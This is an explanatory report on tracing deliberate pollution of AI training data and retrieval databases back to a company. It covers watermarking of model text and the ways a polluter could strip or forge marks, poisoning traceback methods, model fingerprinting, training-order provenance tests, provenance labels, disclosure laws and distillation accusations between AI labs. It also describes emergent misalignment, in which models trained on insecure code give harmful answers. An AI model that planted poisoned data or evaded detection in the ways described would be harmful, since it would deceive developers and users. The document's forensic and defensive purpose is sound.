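Text watermarks were rare before 2026, but several large developers now use them or have promised to. The main reason is a European Union rule that requires providers to mark AI-generated content.

Google started before the rule and has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026). It is less clear who outside Google can test an ordinary web page for the watermark.

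Anthropic has adopted a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide, including when customers use Claude through another company's cloud service. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, but six of the older ones may not mark text reliably when a customer changes the settings that control how randomly they choose words. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* reports that the mark applies to texts of more than 200 tokens.

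Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot check text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, law enforcement, journalists and independent researchers. Some businesses can use it to check their own Claude output. Rival developers are not on the list, so a victim of pollution might have to go through a researcher or a regulator. Even then, the detector could only show whether Claude was involved, because other developers use different keys and sometimes different methods.

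OpenAI has been more cautious. In 2024 it decided not to watermark ChatGPT's text, after almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it did. In October 2026 it announced a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but only in the EU. Search Engine Journal reports that customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models can turn on watermarking, which is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* quotes OpenAI as saying that this restriction is partly due to the watermark's limited reliability.

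Meta and Microsoft have also signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. Signing does not show that a company's models already mark their text or that the marks work.

### How a deliberate polluter could avoid or misuse the mark

These systems can identify text from people who use a model in the normal way. But a polluting developer controls the software that adds the mark, so its staff can run the model without it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually do the same. Researchers have trained watermarks into a model's parameters so that the mark is harder to leave out, but a developer could still keep an unmarked copy.

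A polluter that uses a watermarked model can weaken or remove the watermark by rewriting the text. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark.

Partial rewriting is less safe for the polluter than the 17% detection rate suggests, because investigators can test many pages together. Suppose they have 200 polluted pages and a detector that falsely flags 1% of unmarked pages. They would expect two flagged pages if none were marked, but 34 if all were marked text with a quarter of the words replaced. An excess that large would be hard to attribute to chance. A polluter can avoid this problem by thoroughly rewriting every page, perhaps with an unmarked model.

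Watermarks can also implicate an innocent company. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of watermarks and related methods, includes forgery among the attacks that such methods need to withstand. But a polluter could frame a competitor without forgery by having the competitor's model write, translate or rephrase the text. The mark would be genuine, and the detector would correctly identify the model. Claude's mark contains nothing that identifies the customer.

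Misidentification could even happen by accident. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model entirely on marked text, they found the mark in 30,000 tokens of the model's own replies, with p-values of around 10⁻¹⁰. A model distilled from a competitor's could therefore produce text with a faint copy of the competitor's mark. Investigators could hardly detect it in one 200-token page, but they might if they pooled 150 such pages, and they would then identify the wrong company. The danger is probably smaller on the open web, because Sander and colleagues chose prompts that made the trace easier to find. In their tests, the trace also nearly disappeared when each green list depended on four preceding tokens instead of two.

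How much a mark should count against its owner therefore depends on how careful polluters are. For example, a polluting developer might leave its own mark on the text 5% of the time, while other polluters might use that developer's model, and leave its mark, 20% of the time. The mark would then be four times as likely to appear if someone else were responsible, so finding it should make investigators less suspicious of the developer. If polluting developers were careless enough to leave their own marks 60% of the time, the mark would be three times as likely to appear if the developer were responsible. These percentages are invented, and nobody has real ones, but a company that knows how watermarks work has every reason to be careful.

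### Outside key holders and compulsory marking

Some of these weaknesses come from how companies currently run their watermarks. An independent body could reduce them by holding every developer's key and running the tests itself. A victim would no longer have to ask the suspect for help or show its training data to a competitor, and the suspect could not misreport the result. No large developer appears to have agreed to this. The body would need very good security, because anyone who stole the keys could forge every developer's watermark. It would also need stricter thresholds, because checking a page against 20 keys raises the chance of a false match from one in 90,000 to about one in 4,500.

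OpenAI's survey suggests that a company could lose customers if it watermarks its text and its competitors don't. A law requiring every provider to watermark would give customers less reason to switch. It would also make an unmarked public service easier to spot and give regulators grounds to question the provider. But it would do little about text that a company secretly generates for itself, unless someone could inspect the company's internal systems.

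Perhaps the best use of watermarks in a pollution case is to rule out sources. Suppose the large developers all mark the output of their public services, and an independent tester examines 20 polluted pages of 400 tokens each. If one of these services produced the pages, nobody edited them, and the detector finds 95% of marked passages, it would almost certainly find a mark on at least one page. If a quarter of the words had been replaced and the detection rate fell to 17%, the chance of missing the mark on all 20 pages would still be only about 2%, assuming the misses are independent. Finding no marks would therefore make the public services an unlikely source, and investigators could concentrate on unmarked models, human writers and thorough rewriting.

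Even if a company's public service is ruled out, the company could still have generated the text with an internal model. To clear itself, it would have to show that its internal models also watermark everything they write, or that it has complete records of what its staff generated. An honest developer might accept outside checks on this to protect itself against false flags. If most large developers did so, a refusal would draw attention. It would not prove guilt, because companies also have ordinary reasons to keep outsiders away from their internal systems.

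## What can forensic analysis show when there is no watermark?

Without a watermark, forensic analysis can sometimes find the training texts that caused a specific fault in a model, and it can suggest which of several known models generated them. Neither result is reliable enough to support an accusation by itself. A developer can search for harmful texts using only its own model and training set, but it needs samples or records from other companies' models to identify which model generated them.

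### Tracing a fault back to the training data

Traceback starts from a known fault and works back to the training examples that caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for programs that classify images or detect malware. Suppose an attacker has planted images that make a classifier mistake any stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. The investigators have one misread image, the model and all its training data. They proceed as follows:

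1. They sort the training examples into groups according to how each one affects the model's parameters.
2. They estimate how the model would behave if it had never learned from a particular group.
3. If it would still misread the sign, the attack did not depend on that group, so they discard it.
4. They regroup the remaining examples and repeat the process until only the responsible ones are left.

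The method tests examples in groups because removing a single poisoned one barely changes the model. The others still have the same effect. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, an older technique that estimates each example's contribution separately. On a small image classifier, less than 69% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. On a larger dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

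Across six types of attack, at least 98.4% of the examples the group method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. Shan and colleagues emphasised the first figure because a wrongly flagged example can lead to a false accusation. At that precision, about four of every 250 flagged documents would be clean. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the method does less well on unbalanced training data, and web text is very unbalanced.

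Traceback also has to start from a specific failure, such as the misread stop sign. A developer whose new model is slightly worse at everything has no such failure to trace.

### Comparing gradients

A newer approach could make traceback cheaper for language models. When a model trains on an example, the gradient describes how each parameter should change to reduce the error on that example. Two texts can look unrelated and still push the parameters in similar directions. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, use this to find training examples that make a model less safe. In simplified form, the score of a training example x is

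s(x) = average of g(x) · g(y) over a set of bad outputs y

where g is the gradient and the dot product is large when two gradients point in similar directions. A high score means that training on x would also make the bad outputs more likely.

A full gradient has one number for every parameter, which is too many to store for each example. Reddy and colleagues therefore compress it to 64 numbers per layer and calculate it only for the model's last four blocks. This let them process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

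They tested the idea on models that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar but secure ones against those harmful answers. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure program, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

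Even the better result is too weak to show that an individual document is polluted. Suppose a dataset has a million harmless documents and 250 polluted ones, and the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread. If investigators set the threshold so that 1% of harmless documents exceed it, they would flag about 10,000 harmless documents and 55 polluted ones. Fewer than one in 180 flagged documents would be polluted. The score could help investigators decide what to read first, but they would need other evidence about each document.

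Computing cost may be less of an obstacle than precision. At the same speed, three billion documents of similar length would take about 3,200 hours, or 32 hours on a hundred times as many chips, which a large developer could afford. But Reddy and colleagues tested only fine-tuning data, and they calculated the gradients for the large dataset with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. It is unclear how well the scores would work for a document that appeared once among the trillions of tokens used to train a much larger model.

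Removing the 20% of examples with the highest scores made models safer. For a small Qwen model, it reduced the success rate of an attack meant to elicit answers to harmful requests from 47.7% to 37%. When a language model instead read the examples and chose which 20% to remove, the rate was 47.3%. Harmful training data can therefore look harmless to a person or a language model reading it.

But nobody had planted these examples to cause harm. They came from Tulu 3, a popular public dataset, and the removed ones more often included failed program runs and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues describe these patterns as only suggestive. An investigator can find that a document damaged a model and still learn very little about why somebody wrote it.

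### Why a searchable database is easier

Traceback works best when the suspicious texts are still separate from the model. Many chatbots look up texts in a database before they answer, a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation. Someone who plants false texts in that database can change the answers without affecting the model's training.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a tool called RAGForensics for this case (*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025). When a user reports a wrong answer, the tool fetches the five texts closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one encourages that answer. It removes those that do, then fetches and checks replacements until it has five harmless texts.

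Zhang and colleagues tested the tool with three attacks on three sets of questions. It classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of the texts correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones, and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues' method, adapted to the same task, classified between 66.6% and 100% correctly.

The task is easier because the system consults only a handful of texts for each question. Investigators can see which ones it used, delete them and ask the question again within seconds. If the wrong answer persists, the cause is probably elsewhere, such as in the model's training. In pretraining, by contrast, billions of documents affect the same parameters, and no record shows which of them led to a particular answer. To find out how the model would have answered without a given document, investigators must retrain the model or estimate the result.

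Even in a database, a careful attacker can make planted texts harder to trace. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, found that RAGForensics fails when the attacker disguises the connection between the planted text and the wrong answer. The paper introduces RAGOrigin, which also measures how much each text raises the chance of that answer, and tests it on databases of up to 16.7 million texts. RAGForensics also cannot trace attacks that cause random errors instead of one chosen answer, the database equivalent of a general decline.

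A developer could apply part of this approach to pretraining data. If its model unexpectedly favours one aircraft manufacturer, for example, the developer can search its training set for texts that praise that manufacturer, then train small models with and without them. This would give direct evidence of the texts' effect, at least in small models. But it only works if the developer notices the bias first and the polluted texts express it openly enough for a search to find them.

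### Identifying a model by its style

Investigators can compare suspicious texts with samples from candidate models. Models differ in their sentence lengths and in how often they use certain words, headings, lists and punctuation. These unintended regularities are called fingerprints. Liu and colleagues point out that matching fingerprints gives a probabilistic result, whereas a watermark allows a test with a secret key.

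To build a classifier, researchers give the same prompts to every candidate model and convert each answer into a list of numbers, such as how often each word appears. A common type of classifier, logistic regression, then learns a set of weights for each candidate. For a new text with numbers x, the probability it assigns to candidate k is

P(k) = e^(w_k · x) / Σ_j e^(w_j · x)

where w_k contains the weights for candidate k and the sum runs over all candidates. These probabilities always add up to 100%, even if none of the candidates wrote the text.

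*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used this type of classifier to study 19 models from eight families. The main test had one model from each family: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each model answered 799 open-ended prompts, and about 95% of the answers were longer than 50 words. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the classifier's accuracy as the researchers altered the answers.

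| State of the text | Structure and format only | Words and letter sequences only | All signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.4% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Words at the beginning and end removed | 48.8% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Formatting removed as well | 41.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols removed as well | 25.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased by a language model | 48.1% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
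| Fully paraphrased, with all the removals above | 23.1% | 53.9% | 55.9% |

Most of the evidence of a text's source is in its choice of words, so removing headings and lists would do little to hide it. Even a full paraphrase left the source recognisable in more than half of cases, so a polluter could not rely on asking another model to reword the text.

Short texts are much harder to attribute. After the harshest treatment, the classifier identified the right model about half the time from the whole answer, but only about 22% of the time from the first 50 words and 27% from the last 50.

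The type of writing matters even more. When the classifier was trained on other sets of prompts, it identified 95% of arguments and advice and 85% of explanations, but only 36% of texts that the models had rewritten from existing ones. The original text determines much of the wording in a rewrite, which leaves less room for a model's own style. A polluter could therefore hide easily by asking a model to insert subtle mistakes into programming tutorials that people wrote, instead of asking it for new ones.

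A change of language also weakens the evidence. A classifier trained on English answers was right 39% of the time on Chinese answers and 35% of the time on Persian ones. The models wrote these answers directly in Chinese and Persian, so the result does not show how the classifier would perform on text translated from English.

An earlier paper, *FDLLM* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned a language model to recognise the output of 20 others, using 90,000 texts in English and Chinese. Translating the texts reduced the detector's F1 by 54.5%, and polishing them reduced it by 27.3%. F1 is a score that falls both when the detector names the wrong model and when it misses the right one. Replacing words with synonyms caused the detector to fail less than 7% of the time.

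FDLLM's F1 score was only 49.9% on an unfamiliar set of questions to which the models gave similar answers. The classifier of Modarres and colleagues averaged 75.5% accuracy on unfamiliar sets of prompts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different candidate models, languages and metrics. Both studies suggest that a classifier's accuracy on familiar material is a poor guide to how it would perform on somebody else's web pages.

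### When the true author is missing from the list

The accuracy figures apply only when one of the listed models wrote the text. In an investigation, the list may be incomplete, and a polluting developer could use an internal model that nobody outside the company has sampled.

An unlisted model can greatly reduce the value of a match. Suppose the classifier is 81% accurate for each of its eight listed models and spreads its mistakes evenly. It would attribute an unaltered text to model A 81% of the time if A wrote it, and about 2.7% of the time if one of the other seven did. A match with A would then be about 30 times as likely if A wrote the text as if another listed model did. But if an unlisted model writes so much like A that the classifier attributes 40% of its texts to A, a match would be only about twice as likely if A wrote the text as if the unlisted model did.

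Testing many pages does not solve the problem, because pooling pages reduces random errors but doesn't correct for a model missing from the list. With 100 pages from the unlisted model, A would receive about 40 matches, while the other seven candidates would receive fewer than nine each on average, so A would wrongly look like the clear match.

Investigators can add a public model to a detector once they have samples from it. Fu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95% on "unseen" models such as GPT-4.1 and Phi-4, but they first gave the detector a small number of labelled samples from each. This helps keep a detector up to date, but it doesn't help with a model that investigators cannot obtain.

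Closely related models are also hard to distinguish. When Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of Llama models, accuracy ranged from 61% to 72%, where guessing would have given 50%. For Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, it was 66%. This matters less if both models belong to the same company, since investigators mainly want to know whose model it was.

A student model's style can still differ from its teacher's after distillation. The study's classifier distinguished teacher from student 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. The classifier was given samples from both models, so these results don't show how often it would attribute the student's text to the teacher if the student were not among the candidates.

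Frequent updates create a similar problem. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and varied the strength of the change. Stronger changes made a model easier to distinguish from the original, but neighbouring versions of the Llama model remained almost indistinguishable. A classifier may therefore recognise a model after a small update but become less reliable as more updates follow.

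Large developers now release new model versions every few weeks, and some older ones become unavailable. Investigators need samples from the version in use when the suspicious pages were written, which may be months before anyone notices the damage. An independent archive that regularly collected answers from every public model would help, but it would not cover internal models.

### Testing a text against a training run

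A different type of test does not need a list of candidates. It checks whether a text has any statistical connection to one particular model's training run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases its tests on the order in which a model saw its training data. A palimpsest is a parchment that still shows traces of earlier writing beneath the latest text. Language models similarly retain traces of their whole training run, but the traces of recent examples are slightly stronger.

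Developers normally shuffle their training data. An independent model may have trained on the same web pages, but it is unrelated to the random order another developer used, so a clear match with that order is strong evidence of a connection. Similar behavior alone could easily mislead an investigator, because developers share so many sources. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own modified version.

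They developed three tests, which need different amounts of access.

| Test | Access to the suspected user | Records from the model's developer | Typical amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Ability to send prompts to the suspected user's model | Training texts and their order | 100,000 to 5 million tokens of queries |
| Overlap | Only text that the user published | Training texts and their order, in a searchable index | Over a million tokens |
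| Retraining | Only text that the user published | Training data and a saved copy of the model from late in training | A few hundred tokens |

In the query test, the examiner measures the probability the suspected model assigns to each training text, compares it with the probability from an unrelated reference model, and checks whether the difference tends to be larger for texts that came later in training. The correlation is usually small, between 0.001 and 0.1. But with a million texts, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten standard deviations from zero.

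Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 modified versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower. According to its public documentation, the widely used research model Pythia 2.8B Deduped was trained on a dataset without duplicates. The test matched it to the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, so the documentation appears to be wrong.

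The query test can show that a company's chatbot is a modified version of someone else's model, but it does not link that chatbot to any web page. Tests that use only published text are more relevant to pollution, though less practical.

The overlap test counts sequences of eight tokens that appear both in the suspicious text and in each batch of training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. For an unmodified model with 6.9 billion parameters, the typical p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million, which is equivalent to 96,000 pages of 200 tokens each. The test might help with a very large campaign, but a few hundred polluted pages would provide far too little text.

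The retraining test needs far less text. Starting from a saved copy of its model, the developer repeats the last part of training several times, each time with the data in a different order. If the original model assigns the suspicious text an unusually high probability compared with the retrained copies, the text probably came from the original or a closely related model. For tiny models trained on simple stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001.

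Results for larger models were promising but unstable. Using existing copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained a typical p-value of 0.0014 from 640 tokens. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.000001 to 0.06, so some texts gave strong evidence and others almost none. They had only two copies for comparison, and more would make the results steadier but require more computing. These p-values are approximate, unlike those from the query test.

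Further training can also hide the connection. In the experiments with tiny models, the retraining test could no longer detect it once the user fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as the developer used in pretraining. A negative result therefore does not rule out that a developer generated the text with a modified model.

The greatest difficulty in a pollution case, as with watermark keys, is that the suspected developer holds the training records, so the victim needs its cooperation. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only part of its training order, such as the order of its Wikipedia articles, to let others verify a result. This would keep most of its data private, but someone would still have to check that the disclosed records were genuine.

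### What an examiner could testify to

An examiner should separate findings about damage from findings about authorship. If traceback identified a set of documents and a model retrained without them no longer had the fault, the examiner could testify that the documents probably caused it. Without retraining, the examiner would be safer saying that the evidence points to those documents and giving the method's error rates on similar data.

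An examiner who finds a stylistic match might responsibly say, "Of the eight models I tested, these pages most closely resemble samples from model A. I cannot exclude a model I did not test." The examiner should also give the error rate for texts of the same length, language and type, including rewritten ones. The 81% accuracy on complete, unaltered answers would be misleading for a 50-word extract or an edited tutorial.

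Modarres and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic tool and warn against basing decisions about individuals on it alone. The same caution seems right for companies, especially when a mistaken accusation could benefit the competitor who supplied the texts.

A strong result from a training-order test would justify a firmer statement. With a p-value of 0.001, the examiner could testify that a result at least this strong would occur in about one in 1,000 tests if the text had no connection to the model's training run. This does not mean there is only a one in 1,000 chance that the two are unconnected. If the examiner had tested 100 unrelated models, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one match that strong, assuming the tests were independent. The examiner should therefore disclose every test, including those that found nothing.

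Before relying on any of these methods, a court could test the examiner on similar pages whose authors only the court knows. Some of these pages should come from models that are not among the examiner's candidates. An examiner who confidently attributes those pages to a candidate model should not testify about who wrote the polluted pages. An examiner who passes the test could still only identify a model or its close relatives, and would need other records to show which company used it.

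## Which records could tie pollution to a company and not only to its model?

The records most likely to tie pollution to a company are the hosting accounts, payments, log-ins and staff messages involved in publishing it. Provenance labels and disclosure laws help much less, because a polluter can leave off a label and the laws mostly require only summaries. AI companies have used account records to accuse named rivals of distillation, but a polluter doesn't need an account with its victim.

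Even if investigators match text to a model with certainty, many parties could have published it, including the developer's customers, its rivals and, if the model is open-weight, anyone who runs it.

The publisher may not know which model it used. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and collected the exchanges for training. A customer who put one of those answers online would think Kimi had written it. A forensic test might correctly trace the answer to Claude, although neither Anthropic nor Moonshot had published it.

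### Signed provenance labels

Content Credentials are signed labels that record where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains the standard behind them. An image generator would label a picture as follows:

1. The software writes a manifest, a short record of facts about the picture, such as the tool that made it and whether the tool used AI.
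2. It runs the picture through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and adds this hash to the manifest. Changing one pixel would produce a completely different hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the company's private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can create it.
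4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms that the public key belongs to the company.
5. Anyone who receives the picture can use software to recalculate the hash, check the signature and confirm that the certificate comes from a trusted authority.

If every check succeeds, the picture has not changed since the company's software signed it, but the statements in the manifest could still be false. The certificate identifies the signer, which is usually the provider of the tool and not the customer who typed the request. A valid label, like a watermark, can therefore fail to show who requested the picture.

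The standard works best for images, video, audio and PDFs, which have room for a manifest inside the file. Plain text doesn't, so recent versions of the standard write the manifest as invisible characters within the text. Very little web text carries such a manifest, and retyping the text or pasting it through software that deletes unusual characters removes it. Correcting a single comma leaves the manifest in place, but its hash no longer matches the text. Developers also reduce web pages to clean text before training, so a label on the original page may never reach the training set.

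A missing label is almost no evidence of pollution. If all polluted pages and 99.9% of ordinary pages have no label, a missing label raises the odds that a page is polluted by a factor of only 1.001.

A valid signed label on a polluted page would be strong evidence that a particular company's tool produced it. Adding that signature to other text requires the private key, so forgery is harder than with a watermark, although a polluter can still frame a competitor by using its tool. Signatures may be more useful for prevention than for attribution. A developer could give more weight to pages signed by publishers it knows, which would make anonymous pollution less effective even if the polluter is never identified.

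### What the law requires companies to mark or disclose

Two articles of the EU's AI Act and two California laws now require AI companies to mark their output or describe their training data. None requires a public record of the individual pages a company trained on or posted.

| Law | Applies since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) | Providers mark AI-generated content, including text, so that software can detect it |
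| EU AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) | Developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content |
| California SB 942 | 2 August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users put hidden labels in images, video and audio |
| California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Developers publish a general description of their training datasets |

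SB 942 requires a label that gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. That is almost exactly what an investigator would want, but the law does not cover text.

Article 50 covers text, and it also requires anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest to say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. These rules should make ordinary AI text easier to recognise, but a company secretly polluting the web would presumably ignore them.

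Disclosures required by law might show that two developers used the same sources, but they contain little detail. In the European Commission's template for Article 53, large developers list the names of their crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. A site with a few hundred polluted pages would almost certainly fall outside that 10%. Developers must also document their data sources and filtering methods. The EU's AI Office can request these documents, but the public cannot.

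AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or modified their data, and for what purpose. A general statement that a developer removed low-quality pages would probably satisfy the law. The statement could still matter if an investigator found that the developer had also removed a specific set of pages for another reason.

### What hosts and crawlers record

Somebody has to create and usually pay for the place where a page appears, so the host often has the best evidence of who published it. If one of the polluted tutorials is on a rented website, the company that sold the domain name has the buyer's contact and payment details. The hosting company may have the IP addresses used to log in and the times when files changed. A code-sharing platform has similar account records. It also shows a public history of changes, but the author's own computer supplies the name and date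 on each change, so both are easy to fake.

The web crawler Common Crawl stores each page with its web address, the time of collection and the server's IP address. If a false claim is missing from the March copy of a page and present in the April copy, somebody added it in between. If a hundred apparently unrelated sites add the same claim within two days, the claim probably came from a common source. The IP address is weaker evidence of who that source is, because a large host may run thousands of unrelated sites from the same address.

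Common Crawl is public, but only some people can obtain a host's private records. In the United States, federal law lets criminal investigators subpoena a subscriber's name, address, log-in times, IP addresses and means of payment. A private company usually has to sue the unknown publisher as "John Doe" and then ask the court for permission to subpoena the host. Many courts require some evidence of wrongdoing before they allow an anonymous speaker to be identified. English courts can order similar disclosure from a third party that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently. These routes may fail if the host is in a country that does not cooperate.

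Records may also disappear before anyone asks for them. Suppose a polluter posts pages in January, a crawler collects them in March and the affected model comes out in October. A host that deletes log-in records after 90 days will no longer have those from January. US authorities can require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days at a time, but they must first know which provider to ask.

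The model's provider may have records too. OpenAI traced a post about alleged American hacking of mobile networks to the ChatGPT account that generated it, and found that X accounts linked to another suspected influence campaign had shared the post. A provider could similarly search its logs for polluted text and identify the customer who generated it. Such a search can help clear an honest provider, but it is less useful when the provider is the suspect, because the provider controls the logs.

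### How companies have accused their rivals of distillation

Distillation accusations show how AI companies identify a rival in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

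Anthropic stated "high confidence" in all three attributions. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. The DeepSeek accounts showed shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. In Moonshot's case, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

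For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the activity with the company's public product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This timing would be weak evidence on its own, since ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models.

Most of this is the type of evidence a pollution case would need, because it concerns people and infrastructure rather than writing style. But Anthropic published only a description of it, so outsiders cannot check how closely the requests matched the staff profiles or whether somebody could have imitated them.

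Anthropic has since made larger accusations. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises a June letter to US lawmakers in which the company attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In its September report, Anthropic put the figure for May to July at over 151 million, again with high confidence. The report says that Alibaba mainly used two pools of fraudulent accounts, and that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking an account to Alibaba is therefore not enough to show that Alibaba made every request sent through it. Anthropic would have needed other evidence to tell the companies' requests apart, such as the fixed instruction that it says Alibaba added to each request to extract Claude's reasoning.

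The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They presented the companies' role as fact and called the Chinese government's awareness of it "likely". They also advised US developers who suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers, a form of antidistillation.

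The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models that each company allegedly copied from and the skills it wanted, but no accounts, IP addresses or payment records. The agencies may be withholding such evidence to protect their sources, but readers have to take the attribution on trust.

Readers can check the dates, however, and those in one entry are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period and months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong end date. The error is a good reason to ask for the underlying evidence, though it does not show that DeepSeek is innocent.

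OpenAI was more cautious in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, which includes a section on attribution. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI was unsure whether a single actor was behind all the activity and attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot. OpenAI had seen 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and then found related prompts from a wider group of over 15,000 users.

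The size of the core cluster is unclear because OpenAI did not say how many users it had linked to Moonshot (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence in the post for the attribution. OpenAI told him it would not share more "for security reasons".

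The method of attack would be poor evidence of who was responsible. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to write it out. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers tested a similar attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, when OpenAI first noticed the activity at low volume, so some of the earliest requests could have come from researchers with no connection to Moonshot.

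### How the accused have responded

China rejected the US agencies' advisory the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) includes a translation of the Commerce Ministry's reply, which called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

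Moonshot denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model through distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside the company also pointed to a lack of evidence at the time. The US agencies and OpenAI have made more specific accusations since then but have not published account-level proof.

The ministry has a point about double standards. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But the ministry does not answer the more serious part of the accusation, that the companies used false identities and stolen payment details to get access.

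Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies have all named Moonshot, which makes the case against it look stronger, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers and the authorities. If all three relied on the same list of suspicious addresses, an error in the list would affect all of them. The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic, for example, argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it already supported.

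The accusations are probably right about at least some of the companies, given the range of evidence Anthropic describes. But the accusations alone would not satisfy a neutral judge, who would want to see the logs and hear the companies' explanations.

### Why pollution leaves fewer records

A company that wants to distil a rival's model usually has to contact the rival's servers many times. Anthropic's February figures work out at roughly 670 exchanges per account. The repetition helped Anthropic detect the distillation campaigns, because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

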